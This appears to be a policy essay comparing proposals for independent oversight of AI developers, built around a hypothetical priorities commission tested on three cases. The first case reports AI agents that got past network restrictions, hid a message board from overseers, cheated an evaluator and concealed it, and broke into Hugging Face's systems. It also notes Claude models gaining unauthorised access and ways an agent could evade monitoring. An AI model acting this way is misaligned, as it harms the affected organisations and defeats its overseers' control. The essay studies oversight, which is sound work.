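Access lets outsiders find things they would otherwise miss. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. Two researchers with deep access found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. They also found that when the review began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. Nobody could have discovered that gap from OpenAI's published papers. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

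Amodei has pointed to bank supervision as a model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues object that the plan lacks three things that make bank supervisors effective. A bank can't stop paying its supervisor because it dislikes her conclusions. She has a known series of steps to take if the bank ignores her, and she has the power to act at the end of them. An evaluator with a desk, a laptop and even the right to publish has none of these. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company that paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars. Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts, and both firms collapsed.

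Their remedy is to turn the evaluators into supervisors. All participating companies would pay into a pool that funds the teams. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the company's board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The supervisor could stop a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
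- letting AI agents work outside a sealed test environment

The company would grant these powers by contract, so no government would have to pass a law first. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract is weakest when it matters most. A company facing a stop on years of work could withdraw, reorganise itself or move the project to another country. No company would want to be the only one bound, so the stops would take effect only after an agreed number had signed. That is fair to the first company to sign, but a few reluctant companies could delay the scheme by waiting to sign.

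Evaluators are a good substitute for an inspectorate in the short run, because they can see more than a visiting inspector and don't need a treaty. But they are poorly suited to challenging priorities, because their job is to check whether a company keeps its commitments, and a team inside one company can't easily tell what all the companies are neglecting. They could still help a body that does challenge priorities by confirming simple facts, such as how much of a company's computing power goes to safety research, if their contracts let them share such figures.

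### The proposals compared

The table shows the strongest power each proposal would give an overseer. Where a proposal is vague, the entry is a judgement about what it implies.

| Proposal | Strongest power | Independence | Permanence | Capacity to challenge priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency, 2021 version | Stop, through governments and the Security Council | Independent of companies, but states control it | High, if states ratify a treaty | Low |
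| International AI Agency, 2026 version | Publish | Unclear, since companies could be among the founders | Unclear, since a coalition would start it | Moderate, if members widened its tasks |
| US-led forum | Ask, unless the American government adds more | Low towards the United States | Depends on the American government | Low |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Ask | Low towards its member states, especially China | High, under a treaty | Low as a critic, higher as a funder |
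| UN framework requested in Barbados | Publish, if states agree | Promised, with no details | Undecided | Undecided |
| "Who Can Say No?" body | Publish | High, apart from the levy | Two years of funding and a sunset clause | Limited to questions about control |
| "Who Can Say No?" supervisors | Stop, by contract | Fairly high, with pooled pay | Lasts as long as companies stay in | Low |
| Evaluators inside companies | See, and perhaps publish | Low if the company pays | Lasts as long as the company agrees | Low, but a good source of facts |

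Chesterman's original agency would mainly check compliance with treaty rules, while the supervisors and the evaluators would mainly check compliance with contracts or a company's own promises. The "Who Can Say No?" body would similarly measure answers against a published standard. A framework like the one Guterres requested would probably also emphasise compliance, because governments find it easier to agree on tests and incident reports than on what researchers ought to study.

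Chesterman's 2021 paper comes closest to proposing a body that could challenge priorities when it suggests, separately from its international agency, that each country appoint an AI ombudsperson. This independent official would represent the public and look for harm and injustice from AI that existing rules and institutions couldn't prevent or put right. The ombudsperson could open an inquiry without waiting for a complaint, demand documents, publish the results and recommend changes to laws and practices. Nobody would have to accept the recommendations, but Chesterman considers it best practice to require anyone who rejects them to give reasons.

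That official would have every power on the ladder except the power to stop. Chesterman designed the post for single countries and for harm that AI causes, so an international version would need a wider mandate to ask about research that nobody has done. It could demand documents only if governments passed laws giving it that power. The duty to give reasons would be easier to keep, because governments could make it a condition of public contracts.

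## A worked design, tested on three cases

An international version of Chesterman's ombudsperson would need members, funding and a schedule. The AI Priorities Commission is a hypothetical body that illustrates one way to arrange these, and its founders could change most of the numbers.

### The AI Priorities Commission

Thirty countries found the commission in January 2028 without waiting for the rest, as Chesterman and Hall suggest for their agency. Its mandate has two sentences:

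*The commission shall look for important questions about AI that companies, researchers and funders neglect, and shall object to the neglect in public. It shall not judge whether anyone has broken a law or a promise, or order anyone to stop work.*

The second sentence keeps the commission from checking compliance, which would otherwise tend to crowd out its other work because broken rules attract more news coverage than neglected questions.

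| Feature | Rule | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Twelve commissioners: four AI researchers, five people from medicine, law, economics, psychology and linguistics, and three members of the public | The UN AI Panel's mix of fields, and the residents who questioned Harvard's biologists |
| Appointment | National science academies propose names after an open call, and member states accept or reject the whole list. Commissioners serve a single six-year term, and two leave each year | The UN's open call for its panel, and Robert Watson's lost second term at the climate panel |
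| Company ties | Company employees can be witnesses but not commissioners. People wait one year between leaving a company and joining, and three years before going back | Britain's weak rules on jobs after leaving office |
| Removal | Only for serious misconduct or inability, after outside investigators report, and with the votes of two thirds of all member states | The dismissal of José Bustani |
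| Staff | A director and 59 others, 20 of whom can check developers' technical claims | More than the biological weapons convention's three or four, far fewer than the OPCW's 500 |
| Information | Developers that sell to member governments supply yearly figures, such as the share of computing power they spend on safety, and an accountant checks them. The commission can't enter buildings | The conditions on American research grants |
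| Duty to reply | Developers that sell to member governments have 90 days to answer, with a responsible person, a date and a number. The commission lists those who don't | The US transport secretary's deadline, the tests in "Who Can Say No?" and the Chief Coroner's list |
| Review | Outsiders review the commission every five years. It continues unless three quarters of member states vote to close it | The UN panel on North Korea, which one veto closed |

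Staff may open an inquiry unless nine of the twelve commissioners vote to stop it, a rule borrowed from challenge inspections. Any three commissioners may publish their own objection, because in experiments sincere dissenters helped groups more than assigned ones did. No company receives more than six objections a year.

The commission spends $30 million a year. Sixty staff cost $15 million, an average of $250,000 each including benefits. The part-time commissioners cost $1.8 million, and a research fund like the one in the Human Genome Project costs $10 million. The remaining $3.2 million covers offices, travel, translation and lawyers. No contributor may pay more than 20% of the budget, the cap in "Who Can Say No?", and AI companies together may not pay more than 20%. The founders also pay $30 million into a reserve before the commission opens, which doubles their first-year cost.

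The commission's year starts in May, when the UN AI Panel is due to report what researchers know. The commission searches that report for subjects where the panel found little evidence, and chooses its topics by July. Developers check the facts in August, the commission publishes its objections in early September, and replies are due in early December. Commissioners respond to them in January, and member states meet in March to approve the budget.

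### Case one: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

This case assumes that the commission already existed in 2026. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. No human directed the individual steps. Mission Local reported that the agents were essentially trying to steal the answers to a test. About 1,200 of them found a secret message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

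OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on the panel's brief, add that OpenAI once wiped the message board and that the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the commission could have known |
|---|---|---|
| May | Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic | Nothing |
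| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had attacked it | That there had been an attack, but not whose agent was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Enough to start asking questions |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports | How the agents behaved from late June to mid-July |
| 21 September | The UN AI Panel published its brief | How the incident fitted with wider research |

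In May the commission could not have found out, since even the engineers who saw the traffic didn't know what it meant. It could still have asked every developer how many people watched for cheating during tests, which might have been useful. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that a few months before the incident became public, METR's evaluators had found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". But if the commission had asked on 1 May, the replies would have been due on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The question probably had to go out the previous September to do any good, and it looks more obvious now than it would have then.

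After 21 July the commission could have asked about what other investigators left out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their report is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own, according to Fortune (2026). But it covers only 26 June to 13 July, and Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Those limits left open what the engineers saw in May and whom they told.

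A question about this on 22 July would have required an answer by 20 October. By early November, however, many bodies with stronger powers were investigating. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and the attorneys general of four individual states. News Made Clear's *California sues OpenAI over AI test safety after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one of those four, California's, has since sued OpenAI. Courts can force a company to hand over records, so the commission would have added little on who was to blame.

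The commission could have done more to uncover incidents that other developers hadn't looked for. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Apparently nobody at Anthropic had noticed them before the search. The commission could have asked every other frontier developer to do the same search, then published how many records each had checked.

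People also disagreed about what had gone wrong. OpenAI first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks (*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but was more concerned that training may lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Tucker and colleagues reply that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. They argue that a harmful shortcut was the logical route given a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, and that the remedy is to hold the company liable.

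Each explanation suggests that a different kind of work is neglected. If training is the problem, the commission should ask how many people study why models cheat. If OpenAI was careless, the commission should ask how many people secure the places where developers test their models. Having a lawyer and an economist as well as AI researchers would make the commission more likely to ask both questions.

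The design fails in May, when a warning would have been most valuable. One fix is to require developers to report incidents and near misses, but current laws are too narrow. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident the same way, and that three of the four categories require actual harm. Mission Local reported that a Californian official told legislators the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act did cover the hack but may not cover future incidents.

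Developers might not fight a broader law, since OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the state's own law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The commission would spend $2 million a year on eight analysts to read the reports. The larger problem is that developers would want the reports kept confidential, which is awkward for a body that works by publishing.

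Even a broad law would not have helped in May, because the engineers didn't know they had anything to report. Someone independent would have had to read the agents' messages as they appeared. Putting four such readers at each of five developers, at $400,000 per reader, would cost $8 million a year, more than a quarter of the commission's budget. The outside evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit are better placed to read the messages, and the commission could ask them how much they had been able to read.

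### Case two: a problem that experts call minor

In 2029 the commission takes up a problem that developers and most researchers consider minor. Clinics in many countries now use AI to write notes about patients. Nurses learn where a model tends to go wrong and check those parts carefully, but every few months the developer replaces the model and some of what they have learned is no longer true. Developers aren't worried, because each new model makes fewer mistakes than the last. Eight of the twelve commissioners think the switch itself is dangerous, and staff can find only four papers on it. (The problem, the people and the figures are all invented.)

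On 4 September 2029 the commission publishes an objection to five developers, asking them to study what happens in clinics after an update. It predicts that mistakes will rise from about 2% of notes to 3% in the first month, and says it will withdraw the objection if the rise is less than half a percentage point. The four commissioners who disagree publish their reasons on the same page.

Replies are due on 3 December, and three developers send proper replies. The best comes from a head of health research, who writes that two of her staff already work on updates, that the newest model makes a third fewer mistakes in medical tests, and that she will reconsider in June. A fourth developer sends a page about its commitment to patients, with no name, date or number, so the commission publishes the page under the heading "No answer". The fifth developer sends nothing, and the commission adds its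 name to the public list the next morning.

In January 2030 the commission responds that medical tests assess the new model but not the nurse who is used to the old one. This is reasonable, but nobody knows whether it matters in practice. The commission therefore spends $600,000 from its research fund on a trial, run by a university team that has taken no side. One developer agrees to keep its old model running for a few extra weeks. The researchers pick 20 of 40 clinics at random to switch at the end of April, and the rest wait until June. During May, doctors who don't know which clinics have switched check 10,000 notes from each group.

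They find mistakes in 1.9% of notes from the clinics that switched and 2.0% from the others. With that many notes, a rise of a full percentage point would have been hard to miss, so the commission was wrong. In September 2030 it withdraws the objection and leaves the original text online beneath the correction. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar policy of listing earlier versions of its brief below the current one. If there had been no trial, outside reviewers would still have checked in September 2031, two years after publication, whether the forecast had come true.

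Because of the mistake, four developers each spent about ten weeks of staff time on their replies, and one moved six people onto the problem for nine months. Those four and a half person-years could have gone to other work. The effort did give clinics good evidence that they can stop worrying about updates.

The commission found this error fairly quickly because researchers could count mistakes in clinics within a month. If it had objected that developers were neglecting a catastrophe that might happen in 2045, no trial could have settled it. The commission can only admit that such an objection rests on judgement and keep publishing dissenting commissioners' views. Even where a trial is possible, people who have publicly backed an objection will be tempted to explain away a result that contradicts it.

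One repair is to pay outsiders $1 million a year to try to refute the commission's objections, which would add about 3% to its budget. Another is to require the commission to reply to its critics. The UN panel, for example, did not have to answer when Tucker and colleagues asked why its brief was about the OpenAI incident rather than another. Replying to six serious criticisms a year, at ten weeks of staff time each, would cost the commission roughly $300,000.

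### Case three: a large contributor wants the director gone

In January 2031, just after the commission criticises a country's largest AI company, that country's government demands that member states remove the director. It pays 22% of the commission's budget, the share the United States paid when it had Bustani dismissed. When the other governments hesitate, the government withholds its dues.

The demand itself would probably fail. Outside investigators would have to find serious misconduct or inability, and then 20 of the 30 member states would have to vote for removal. Only a third of the OPCW's members voted to dismiss Bustani, the equivalent of 10 votes out of 30.

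Funding is a separate problem. Without the cap and the reserve, the commission would be short $6.6 million a year, as much as it pays 26 of its 60 staff. With a 20% cap, the government could never have paid more than $6 million, and other funders would have covered the rest. The table is calculated as if all other funders pay on 1 January and the commission spends evenly through the year.

| Protection | Yearly shortfall | How long the commission can carry on unchanged |
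|---|---|---|
| None | $6.6 million | Until 12 October 2031 |
| 20% cap only | $6 million | Until 19 October 2031 |
| One-year reserve only | $6.6 million | About four and a half years |
| 20% cap and one-year reserve | $6 million | Five years |

The cap alone gives the commission one extra week, so nearly all of its protection against this government comes from the reserve. A cap matters more when one contributor would otherwise pay much more than 22%. If a government paid half the budget and then stopped, the reserve would last only two years.

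The design is weaker against several governments acting together. If three members that each paid 20% of the budget withheld their dues, the commission would lose $18 million a year and use up its reserve in 20 months. Capping each member's share at 10% would stretch that to 40 months, but poorer members might have to pay more. An endowment would be safer still, but at a 4% return the commission would need $750 million, or 25 years of its budget, to cover its costs, and few donors would give that much to an untested institution.

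A reserve also makes it easier for other governments to pay late, since they know the commission won't have to close. The charter could copy the UN's rule that a member two years behind on its dues normally loses its vote. That would cost nothing, but it wouldn't deter a government that was ready to leave.

Money also can't stop the director from quietly dropping the next objection to avoid another fight, and outsiders would never learn about it. The commission could make this harder by publishing, each January, every topic that its staff proposed and the commission dropped, along with a log of calls and letters from governments and companies. One clerk could keep the log. Officials would speak less frankly to the director as a result, and some would find ways to speak frankly without leaving a record.
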